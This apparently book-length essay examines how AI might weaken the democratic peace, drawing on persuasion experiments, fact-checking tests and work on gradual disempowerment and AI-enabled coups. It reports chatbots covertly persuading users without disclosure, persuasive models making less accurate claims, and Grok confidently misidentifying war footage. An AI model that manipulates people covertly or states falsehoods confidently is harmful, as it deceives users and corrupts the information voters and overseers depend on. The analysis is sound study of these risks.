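In an experiment, the researcher tells participants that a country is a democracy. In politics somebody has to judge whether it is, and a government that wants a war benefits if the other country is judged undemocratic. Ido Oren argued in 1995 that Americans define democracy so that friends look like the United States and enemies do not. His main example, according to *Shifting perceptions of democracy*, a summary of his article, is Imperial Germany. John Burgess and the future president Woodrow Wilson, two leading American political scientists of the late nineteenth century, admired much about how Germany was governed. Wilson changed his view as Germany and the United States became rivals. Most people today would call Imperial Germany undemocratic, which Oren attributes to the conflict rather than to new discoveries about its government.

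Oren extended the argument to the datasets used to study the democratic peace. Most of them give the United States nearly perfect scores, even for periods when it permitted slavery or denied women the vote. An index by a Finnish researcher consistently gives Finland top scores, well ahead of the United States. If researchers score past enemies as less democratic because they were enemies, part of the correlation between democracy and peace comes from the scoring.

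R. J. Rummel, in a passage quoted in *The Democratic Peace*, objected to counting the Germany of 1914 as a democracy. An unelected emperor controlled foreign policy, commanded the army and could dismiss the chancellor, and the German people had no say in starting the war. Germany would also fail the test Babst used in 1964, since neither voters nor the legislature chose the executive. Rummel also claimed that no democracy at the time saw Germany as democratic. Oren's evidence makes this claim seem too confident, although people can admire a country's administration without thinking it a democracy.

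Owen answers the charge that leaders simply relabel their enemies. He accepts that Americans turned Stalin into "Uncle Joe" when they needed him against Hitler, but he thinks liberals have fairly stable ideas of what a democracy looks like. As an example, he notes that the Soviet nuclear arsenal survived the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, yet within months the American secretary of state was talking of a "democratic peace" with Russia. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Russia had also lost its empire and much of its strength, which gave Americans another reason to feel safer.

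Imperial Germany was easy to reclassify because it mixed democratic and undemocratic features. All adult men could vote for its parliament, but its government was not accountable to that parliament. Americans could accurately stress either fact, depending on whether they liked or feared Germany. A country like Norway or New Zealand would be much harder to reclassify, which suggests that perceptions protect clear democracies better than ambiguous ones.

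### Secret action against elected governments

Covert action tests whether leaders hold the norm themselves, because leaders acting in secret don't have to persuade anyone else. Rosato used American interventions during the Cold War, including the one in Guatemala in 1954, as evidence that they do not. Chile is a harder case to dismiss, because it had been governed constitutionally for decades when voters gave the Marxist Salvador Allende the most votes for president in 1970. President Nixon ordered the CIA to stop him from taking office. The CIA failed, and then funded his opponents. The Chilean army overthrew him in 1973, though historians still dispute how involved the United States was in the coup itself.

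Defenders of the democratic peace reply that these operations were not wars, that several of the targets were fragile democracies, and that American officials feared they would turn communist. The first point is correct but narrow. The last is a substantial concession, since it means leaders can treat an elected government as an enemy because of what they expect it to become.

The secrecy may be a better defence, because Nixon would have had less reason to hide the overthrow of an elected president if he had expected Americans to approve. In Owen's account, citizens and liberal politicians restrain a leader only once they notice that war is near, and a covert operation keeps them from noticing. But governments also hide such operations from the target, its neighbours and rival states, so secrecy alone doesn't prove that the leader feared his own voters. Either way, the norm seems to protect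 democracies from open war far better than from secret interference.

### American pressure over Greenland

Everyone involved in the dispute over Greenland knew that Denmark, a founding member of NATO, is a democracy. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to the presidency, refused to rule out taking the island by force. A year later he said he would not use force, but he still demanded control. Mehdi (2026), in *Control without sovereignty*, counts twenty months of American pressure before the two sides announced a deal. CNA's *Danish PM says 'optimistic' on Greenland talks with US* (2026) reports that the United States, Denmark and Greenland were still negotiating over Trump's demand in mid-September.

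On 18 September 2026 Trump announced an agreement that he said gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland". The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026) compares this claim with the text of the agreement, published four days later. The text reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It bars states outside NATO from setting up military installations unless the parties agree otherwise. It has no end date and takes effect only after the necessary parliamentary procedures. *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim* (Percival, 2026) reports that the United States may expand its base at Pituffik and open two more defence areas. When Trump told reporters in late November that "we got Greenland", Danish officials called the claim inaccurate.

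Much of this fits Owen's theory. A leader who cared more about territory than about shared institutions started a dispute with another democracy, and the dispute ended in a signed agreement without fighting. But other explanations predict the same result. Attacking a NATO member would have wrecked the alliance, and a 1951 treaty already gave the United States military access to the island, so it had little to gain by force. The theory of winning coalitions also predicts that a small democracy will make concessions to a much stronger one.

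The case counts more clearly against Russett's version, because democracies that carried their domestic habits of compromise into dealings with each other would not leave open the use of force to obtain an ally's territory. The people who code the datasets must decide whether refusing to rule out force is a threat, and therefore a militarised dispute, but Danes had reason to take it seriously either way. The norm may still have helped to keep the peace.

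### What AI leaves alone and what it could change

Automating an army doesn't change people's moral objection to attacking a democracy or their belief that democracies are less threatening. But these views may protect democracies less than before, because replacing soldiers with machines could raise support for attacks of every kind.

Suppose 50 per cent of voters would support a strike by piloted aircraft on an autocracy and 38 per cent would support the same strike on a democracy. In the American poll of June 2014, support was 13 points higher for drone strikes than for strikes by piloted aircraft. If removing the pilots added 13 points in both cases, support would rise to 63 and 51 per cent. The gap between the two targets would still be 12 points, but a narrow majority would now support striking the democracy. Nobody has tested whether the two effects add up in this way, and support for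 a real attack on a friendly country would presumably start much lower.

Changing what people believe about the other country is a more direct danger. Owen notes that leaders who want a war with another state already tend to argue that it isn't a democracy. AI could make this easier, with fabricated footage of stuffed ballot boxes, invented dissidents, or arguments fitted to each voter. In the same example, suppose a campaign convinced a third of voters that the target's elections were rigged, and those voters then judged it as they would an autocracy. Support for the piloted strike would rise from 38 to 42 per cent. Even if AI could persuade that many people, an average shift of only four points suggests that deceiving the public about a foreign regime would seldom make an unpopular war popular.

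Whom the campaign reached might matter more than how many. In Owen's account, the people who stop a war are politicians, journalists and scholars who insist that the other side is a democracy. A forgery that made a few hundred of them hesitate for a week could do more harm than one that fooled millions of people who weren't going to speak up. But these politicians, journalists and scholars are also the people best placed to check whether a forgery is real, and AI translation can help them do it.

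Real changes in democracies could have the same effect as false stories about them. If elected governments used AI to watch their citizens much as autocracies do, foreigners might reasonably conclude that those governments now differed little from autocracies, even if they were still generally considered democracies. Citizens' own attachment to democracy could weaken too. The seven-country experiment suggests that this would matter, because people who cared less about democratic norms were less inclined to spare a democracy. Weaker attachment would be harder to repair than a false belief about another country's elections, because fact-checking could not reverse it.

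### Alliances, contact and memory

Many people have visited an old ally, worked with its people or served beside its soldiers, so their view of it doesn't depend on a video they saw this week. They can weigh a false story about the ally against that experience, but they may have nothing to weigh a story about a distant and unfamiliar state against.

Alliances also directly reduce people's support for attacking an ally, whatever they think of its government. Bell and Quek randomly varied whether the target was allied with China and whether it was a democracy. The table shows support for an attack in each case.

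| | Democracy | Not a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ally of China | 30.7% | 35.8% |
| Not an ally | 35.1% | 41.9% |

Being a democracy and being an ally each lowered support for attacking a country by roughly the same amount, and together they lowered it by about 11 points. If respondents stopped believing that an allied democracy was democratic, support for attacking it would rise by about 5 points but remain 6 points lower than for a country that was neither a democracy nor an ally. Bell and Quek describe the pattern as similar to the one Tomz and Weeks found. High levels of trade made almost no difference to support.

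The effect of personal contact with another country is less certain. Burgess had studied in Germany as a young man, and he kept his good opinion of it throughout the First World War, while Wilson gave his up. Thousands of other Americans had studied there, and millions had German parents or grandparents, yet the United States went to war with Germany. Familiarity can make some people slower to turn against a country without preventing their government from going to war with it.

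Memory can also work against a democracy. The French knew Germany very well in 1923, but they remembered the war. New democracies with violent pasts may therefore wait decades before their neighbours trust them, and in the meantime false stories about them will be easy to believe. Memory helps old democracies. Britain or Canada could become much less democratic before most Americans stopped seeing it as a fellow democracy, which would help to keep the peace for a time even after the original reason for it had gone.

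## AI persuasion and public support for war

One way to win support for attacking another country is to spread false stories about it. A government could also use AI to argue for the war itself, talking with each voter individually for as long as the voter keeps replying. The fear that this would free democratic leaders to go to war depends on four assumptions.

1. Public opinion restrains leaders who would otherwise go to war.
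2. AI can change the opinions of large numbers of people.
3. People who want a war will control more of this persuasion than people who oppose it.
4. The change in opinion lasts until the leader has decided.

An American president began the Iran war without majority support, which casts some doubt on the claim that public opinion restrains leaders, though opinion may still have discouraged an invasion. Shifts in opinion matter most when support is close to the level a leader thinks he needs. If he thinks he needs 50 per cent, a gain of three points is enough if he has 48 but does little if he has 30.

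### What happens when people argue with a chatbot

In the largest experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points.

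The 9.4 figure is the number of points opinion moved on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Somebody who started at 40 would end at about 49, still slightly opposed.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the person never added more than one point. About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In a separate test, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be more a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds. A government using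 a chatbot to build support for a war could get most of the persuasive effect without telling it to lie.

Elections are a harder test, because voters already have firm opinions about well-known candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to The Spokesman-Review, roughly one in ten voters in Canada and Poland came to support the candidate the model backed, but only one in 25 did in the United States. About 2,300 people took part in the American experiment. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements and again depended largely on facts, without which they fell by more than half, as Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions*.

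Among the British participants, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third of the effect on voters remained after slightly more than a month. These effects last long enough to matter in a crisis of a few days or weeks, but may not last long enough for a war that a government spends most of a year preparing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

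The AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. AI can also change what people do. In the same research, it raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions.

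### Has anyone tested AI persuasion about a war?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to support starting a war. The British experiments included statements on defence and foreign policy, but their main results combine all the issues.

The closest test of whether AI can change public support for war is about helping a country that was already under attack. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans in December 2024 how far the United States should support Ukraine, from stopping all aid to doing whatever it took to win. A chatbot then spent up to six minutes trying to persuade each of them to support keeping aid at its current level. The conversations reduced Walter's measure of polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and a statistically significant effect remained a month later. They worked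 equally well on liberals and conservatives.

The 20-point difference probably overstates the chatbot's effect. The control group talked to another chatbot, which was instructed to make them more confident in the view they already held, so part of the difference could come from their views hardening. In Walter's study, the chatbot also moderated people's views, making the strongest supporters of Ukraine less supportive and its opponents less opposed. This shows that people will change their minds about a war when a machine argues with them. It is still unknown whether they would come to favour attacking another country, especially a democracy.

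An older experiment used written articles instead of conversations. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six real articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones on the same topics. In a survey of 8,221 Americans in December 2021, 24.4 per cent of people who had not read an article on a topic agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read an AI article and 47.4 per cent of those who read an original. One claim was that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians, and another was that the United States had invented reports of a chemical attack to justify bombing a Syrian air base. Few readers can have known much about these subjects, which helps to explain why a page of text had such a large effect.

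### From a paid conversation to a campaign

In all these experiments, researchers paid people for their attention, whereas a campaign first has to find an audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much difference this makes.

The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the subject came up naturally, and did not tell them what it was doing. A second group used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. A third group received neither treatment.

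Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance, although a broader measure of opinion did show a small effect. The single open conversation changed support by 21 points. The hidden version had so little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and never with four in ten people, even after the researchers added prompts to get people talking about the economy. But people who saw more of the arguments didn't change their minds more, so a passing mention also seems to be much weaker than a real argument.

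AI would also have few chances to persuade people about a war. The experiment ran in August and September 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, yet only 0.7 per cent of conversations were about the war. If each person had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, that would be roughly one conversation about the war for every two people.

The researchers chose basic income because they expected people's opinions on it to be easy to change. Politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas, and few voters have firm opinions. War soon becomes a partisan issue, and voters who trust the president or the opposition can adopt that leader's position without weighing any arguments. The effect was smaller in the American election than in the Canadian and Polish ones, which is consistent with partisanship making voters harder to persuade, though three elections are too few to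 establish this.

Suppose, generously, that an open conversation about a war persuades people as well as the one about basic income did, and that a government wants to raise support for the war by five points.

- **No opposition.** The government needs conversations with about 24 per cent of all voters.
- **The decision is a month away.** If 40 per cent of the effect remains by then, it needs about 60 per cent of voters.
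- **Opponents hold half as many conversations, equally well.** It needs 48 per cent of voters even if the decision is immediate. With a month to wait, one conversation with every voter would not be enough.

These figures are only a rough guide because they mix results from different countries and questions. They suggest that AI persuasion is limited by a shortage of people willing to argue with a machine about foreign policy. Events can change opinion without such conversations. American support for air strikes on the Islamic State, for example, rose by much more than five points over the summer of 2014.

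It is also unclear whether a campaign needs AI to be this persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with a video of a person making the case for immigrants, in an experiment with 5,198 people. Both changed opinions, with no detectable difference between their effects immediately or five weeks later. Earlier research had found this video unusually effective. But campaigns have long had good videos and still struggle to get people to watch them.

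### How the American government argued for invading Iraq

The campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how a government could promote a war without AI. From August 2002, President Bush, Vice President Cheney and other officials told Americans that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They also repeatedly mentioned Iraq alongside the September 11 attacks. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and investigators found no evidence that Iraq had helped with the attacks.

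Many people believed the claims made for the Iraq war, and others that went beyond them. In the summer of 2003, Steven Kull, Clay Ramsay and Evan Lewis asked Americans about three false beliefs: that evidence had been found of close links between Iraq and al Qaeda, that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and that world opinion favoured the war. Support for the war was 23 per cent among people who held none of these beliefs and 86 per cent among people who held all three. Some supporters had probably adopted the beliefs because they already favoured the war.

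But overall support rose less during the campaign than this suggests. In Gallup's polls, 74 per cent of Americans favoured an invasion in November 2001, soon after the attacks, and 53 per cent in August 2002. Over the following months of speeches and briefings, it mostly stayed between the low 50s and mid-60s. In *Going to War in Iraq* (2015), Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus find that Democrats and independents turned against the war during the campaign, especially those who read newspapers.

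The government's campaign for the Iraq war did better with politicians. In October 2002, 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted to authorise the war. Baum and Potter's theory depends on an opposition willing to warn the public, but much of the opposition's leadership had sided with the government. The attacks of 2001 had created a large bloc of support, so the campaign only had to keep enough of it and make opposing the war look risky.

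A president has advantages that no chatbot can supply. Television networks carry his speeches without charge, his party's voters trust him, and he can claim to have seen secret evidence. But a chatbot could have spent an hour going through technical arguments with a voter who doubted the Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons, which no official had time to do. That might have helped with the newspaper readers whom the administration failed to persuade, though they would also have been the most likely to put the same questions to another chatbot.

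### A government and its own citizens

The technology of AI persuasion doesn't itself give people who want a war a great advantage over those who oppose it. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had a second model pick its most convincing replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A peace group could do the same. Governments have more money and better access to the news, but they had these advantages before AI.

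A government that controlled the chatbots people already use would have a real advantage. But in a democracy it would need several competing companies to cooperate, and it would gain little from hidden persuasion if the one-point effect that Velez and colleagues found for basic income is any guide. Users in their experiment were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could catch a company by asking its chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the chatbot were deliberately cautious and that a company could train a more persuasive model, so one point is not an upper limit.

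A government can also influence chatbots without controlling them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in Nature which found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the Chinese media used to train the models, and they found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A free press would give citizens of a democracy some protection from this influence, but if their government took control of the press, the answers they got from AI would gradually change too.

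Official persuasion can fail even when a government has every ordinary means of getting attention, as the absence of a rally effect in 2026 shows. Warnings may also help people resist it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants who read a short general warning before talking to a persuasive model were better protected against its influence. Knowing that a chatbot represents the defence ministry gives voters a similar warning.

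### Foreign states and other countries' voters

Foreign governments tried to push democracies into war long before AI. In October 1990 a fifteen-year-old girl told a group of American congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers in Kuwait take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. She turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador. A public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony, and its client was a group financed by the Kuwaiti government. Several senators repeated the story before the Senate authorised war by 52 votes to 47. Investigators later found no good evidence for the story. Her testimony had reached the people who would vote on the war, though it had not changed the opinion of millions.

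AI makes it much cheaper to produce false stories in quantity. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site stopped copying articles and began having GPT-3 rewrite them. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier peak. In a survey of 880 Americans, its AI-written articles about the war in Ukraine were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible. The operation's best-known success was an invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and some members of Congress repeated it. People rather than AI seem to have thought of the story, but the thousands of rewritten articles around it made the site look real.

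The operators of this campaign wanted Americans to stop helping Ukraine. Five of the six articles that Goldstein and colleagues used also attacked Western sanctions or American military action. Hostile states generally gain when a powerful democracy stays out of conflicts, so much of the foreign propaganda that researchers have studied argues against the use of force. Such propaganda can still lead to war, because an autocracy may attack a democracy if it expects the democracy's partners to do nothing, but that would not be a war between democracies.

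A hostile state might also try to turn two democracies against each other, for instance with forged insults or invented atrocities. Breaking up an alliance would usually serve its purpose just as well, and is much easier than starting a war between them. The two governments can also ask each other whether a story is true.

People also worry about models built in autocracies and used elsewhere. *Do language models favor their home countries?* finds that the Chinese model DeepSeek favours China, though it also rates some Western leaders highly. Favouring China in answers about world leaders is only weak evidence that a model could persuade foreigners to fight.

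### Checking official claims with a chatbot

AI's ability to produce many relevant facts quickly should also help people who want to check whether a claim is true. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, slightly more than the effect of their own open conversation about basic income. The people in those trials had agreed to discuss their beliefs with a machine, so finding an audience is a problem for correction too, except among people who already want to check a claim about a war.

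Chatbots usually debunk foreign propaganda that reporters have already examined. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six popular chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. On average, the chatbots clearly debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge falsehoods less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots replied that Ukraine hadn't bombed it.

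The record on images from the Iran war is much worse. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) collected cases in which people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, about images and videos. Grok said that footage of the bombed school in Minab came from a 2014 attack in Pakistan, and that pictures of the victims' graves came from Indonesia. It said an AI-made video of missiles falling on Israel was real when people asked in English, and linked it to Gaza when they asked in Arabic.

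Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found similar errors in several models. Some treated a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Three did the same with a fake human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Grok misidentified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. The charity counted 39 major errors in five months of testing but doesn't say how many answers were correct, so the error rate can't be calculated. Google replied that the tests used outdated models and that its current models consistently debunked the same claims.

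Timing helps explain why these results differ. NPR asked about stories that NewsGuard had already investigated, some of them months old. Full Fact asked just before it published each of its own articles, when there was often nothing reliable for a chatbot to find. Several models gave corrected answers after the articles appeared, though Grok continued to accept the human chain. Chatbots are therefore least useful in the first hours after an event, when a leader may be deciding whether to retaliate, and become more useful once reporters have investigated it.

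The errors about Minab also show a risk to accountability. Americans who believed Grok would have thought that a strike by their own forces had happened in another country years earlier. A chatbot can mislead doubtful voters in this way without anyone planning it, just by giving a confident wrong answer.

None of these tests covers false claims by the voter's own government, the most important case for democratic control. Some of the evidence against the US government's claims about Iraq was public before the Iraq war. In 2002 Knight Ridder reporters wrote that intelligence officials had doubts, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were not authentic. A chatbot with access to the web could have found both, but it would also have found far more articles repeating the official claims. According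 to a working paper described by NPR, AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A trusted government with a weak case would create much the same conditions, at least until an insider spoke up.

### Which causes of peace need voters who judge for themselves?

Of the causes of peace between democracies, shared values depend most on independent judgement, because they protect another democracy only if people recognise it as one and think that this matters. In Tomz and Weeks's original experiments, support for attacking democracies was 11 to 13 points lower than for attacking other targets. One open conversation moved support for basic income by more than that, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it far less. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a long argument could overcome people's reluctance to attack a democracy, while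 a few slanted sentences would leave it mostly intact.

Accountability also depends on voters, though they can judge a war by its results. Before it starts, they rely on what others say about the threat, the likely deaths and expense, and the chance of success. Afterwards they can see fuel prices and the number of dead, which are harder to dispute. AI could still affect whom they blame. It could do the most harm in a distant war fought without soldiers that voters follow only on screens. Audience costs, the political penalties for backing down from a public threat, depend on voters noticing the retreat, and a government could use AI to excuse it.

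Other restraints depend more on informed politicians than on an informed public. A few legislators who know a claim is false can demand a vote or warn foreign governments that support for the war is weak. But legislators can also be the easiest people to mislead, as Iraq and the incubator story show. Germany's constitutional court can block a deployment regardless of public opinion, provided the government obeys it.

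Persuading voters does not change the military balance between two equal democracies, the damage they could do to each other, or the trade they would lose by fighting. But it may change what a leader is willing to do. An elected leader who avoids a war because he expects to lose it still has that reason if 80 per cent of voters favour the war. If he avoids it only because voters would punish him for the losses, a campaign that convinced them the losses were worth it would remove his reason.

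## States that depend less on their citizens

Governments try to persuade voters because they need votes at elections, and between elections they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If machines replaced people in most of these roles, a leader who lost an argument with the public could safely ignore public opinion, and might eventually stop holding elections that he could lose. Democracies could then remain at peace with each other, but that peace would matter less because fewer countries would be democracies.

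State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, police and fight, and it is separate from democracy. China has a great deal of it without democracy, Denmark has both, and Malawi holds competitive elections but has trouble raising revenue. Capacity has usually required citizens' cooperation, though. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even collecting taxes and keeping order depend mostly on people complying voluntarily. AI could give a government more capacity while making it less dependent on that cooperation, unlike railways, which made states far more powerful but also more dependent on their people.

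### How mass armies helped people win the vote

Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it marched through, so an army of a million would soon have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies at war grew sharply after 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in a campaign, and some eventually included a tenth of the population. They were on average 5.7 times as large in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth. Armies shrank again after about 1970, as cruise missiles and other precise weapons let states strike from a distance. Army size showed no clear change after 1789 across the thirteen powers, although the French Revolution is often credited with creating the mass army.

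The evidence is better for railways than for missiles, because governments mostly built extra track for reasons other than an expected war. But a country that wanted a smaller army anyway might well have bought missiles.

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth (2017), in *Forged Through Fire*, argue that the need for soldiers helped create modern democracy. Governments "desperate for manpower" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books) had to give more attention to ordinary men. They also needed money, which gave property owners something to bargain with. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and in 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men and many women over 30. David Lloyd George, then prime minister, later said that the country had come to see the injustice of forcing millions of men to risk their lives for a policy they had no share in making.

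Statistics support a narrow version of this argument. In countries where some men still couldn't vote, the chance of poorer men gaining the vote in a given year was about 1.5 per cent without conscription, in peace or war. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. Conscription seems to have helped men gain the vote mainly when it put them in danger. These figures rest on only 47 extensions of the vote, and conscription shows no relationship with other steps towards democracy, such as making a government answer to parliament.

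Many states also raised huge armies without becoming democracies. The law professor Rosa Brooks gives Russia and China as examples in her review of *Forged Through Fire*. Onorato and colleagues note that the Chinese communists abolished the privileges of landlords while recruiting in the 1940s. A government that needs soldiers can offer them land, pensions or national pride instead of the vote. The need for mass armies gave ordinary men more bargaining power, but other conditions determined whether they got the vote.

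### Why democracy outlived the mass army

Democracy can last without the conditions that helped people win the vote, such as the need for soldiers. It did not weaken as soon as armies shrank. The United States and most of western Europe gave up conscription and kept holding elections. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy for more than seventy years. Conscript armies also did not protect democracy from coups in Argentina, Chile, Greece or Turkey.

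These countries still needed workers and taxpayers. A better test is the rentier state, which lives on income from something like oil instead of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a precedent for governments that will live on the profits of AI. The Gulf monarchies fit the pattern, since they tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway is an exception, because it is rich in oil but still comes in the top three of the 2025 democracy ranking in *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

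Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If AI made the governments of today's democracies rich, those countries would also have been democracies first. That may not be enough to keep them democratic. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 while living largely on oil, and it is now an autocracy. Neither country shows what would happen if a government could also do without police officers, soldiers and clerks, because no government has ever been able to.

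Pensioners are a more familiar counterexample. Most have stopped working, hardly any could fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in. Politicians still court them because they vote. People can evidently have political influence without being useful to the state, as long as their votes count. But votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result, so this influence depends heavily on whether AI can replace the people in those jobs.

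### Would rulers still have a reason to share power?

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spreads when elites have less to fear from voters and more to lose by refusing to share power with them. Industry made the rich less afraid of redistribution, because a car factory is harder to divide up than a large estate. It also gave them more to lose by refusing, because strikes and urban crowds made repression expensive and the owners of industry profited from an educated workforce.

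Full automation could reverse most of this. Suppose sharing power would cost a ruling group 30 units in higher taxes, while refusing would cost it 40 in strikes and unrest and 10 in policing. The group would share power, because refusing would cost 50 in total. If machines did most of the work and the policing, strikes and unrest might cost only 4 and policing 2. Refusing would then cost less than sharing power, so the group would keep power to itself.

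Economic growth might not change this calculation. The group would still save 24 by refusing, even if AI made it ten times richer. It might spend more than that on welfare, as Gulf rulers do, but welfare doesn't give anyone the power to remove a government. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, expects such autocracies to be unusually stable because they would keep popular support without sharing power. He also cites research showing that economic development makes democracies less likely to start sliding towards autocracy but doesn't help them once they have started.

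The example assumes that someone is deciding whether to grant democracy. In an established democracy, a leader has to take power away from people who already have it, which is harder. Voters could also use their power while the state still needed them to tax the profits of AI and share ownership widely.

Democracy's short history is a vaguer reason to worry, and weak evidence about whether democracy will last. States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for around two hundred. Some trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch hunts in Europe. Others, like the spread of Christianity, have lasted for millennia. Industrial society is as new as modern democracy, and its age is also weak evidence about whether it will last.

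### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of their governments without anyone planning it. Their argument about states runs roughly as follows:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, security and administration.
2. AI will be able to do this work, and competition will push governments to use it.
3. Citizens will then lose influence over the state, even if elections continue.
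4. They will struggle to reverse the change, because the companies that profit from AI will also gain influence over laws and public opinion.

Governments serve people partly because they depend on them, but the examples of pensioners and Norway suggest that this isn't the only reason. Kulveit and colleagues go further than the evidence when they attribute most of states' good behaviour to this dependence.

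Competition between countries creates more pressure to automate some parts of government than others. A country whose enemy has an automated army may have to build one too. Courts and election offices don't face that pressure, so a country could keep people in those jobs at a modest cost without becoming easier to conquer.

Elections would probably mean less if politicians took their policies from AI systems and the laws became too complicated for citizens to follow, although voters already know little about most laws and judge governments largely by results such as prices, wages and safety. The greater danger is that a government could lose an election and stay in power. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help the authorities predict and prevent unrest, which would take away the public's last resort against a government that refused to leave.

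*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A crisis or a political backlash could interrupt the process and give citizens time to protect themselves. AI has progressed quickly so far, but governments adopt it much more slowly, and they can't replace a police force as quickly as a company can release a model. Citizens' safety may depend on passing the necessary laws while they still have the power to insist on them.

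### Coups with fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the premise that a would-be dictator has always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers got into the building and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

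If a coup needs ten commanders and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of going along with it, the chance that all ten do is about 11 per cent. If it needs only two, the chance is 64 per cent. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join whoever seems to be winning, but it is still easier to find two accomplices than ten.

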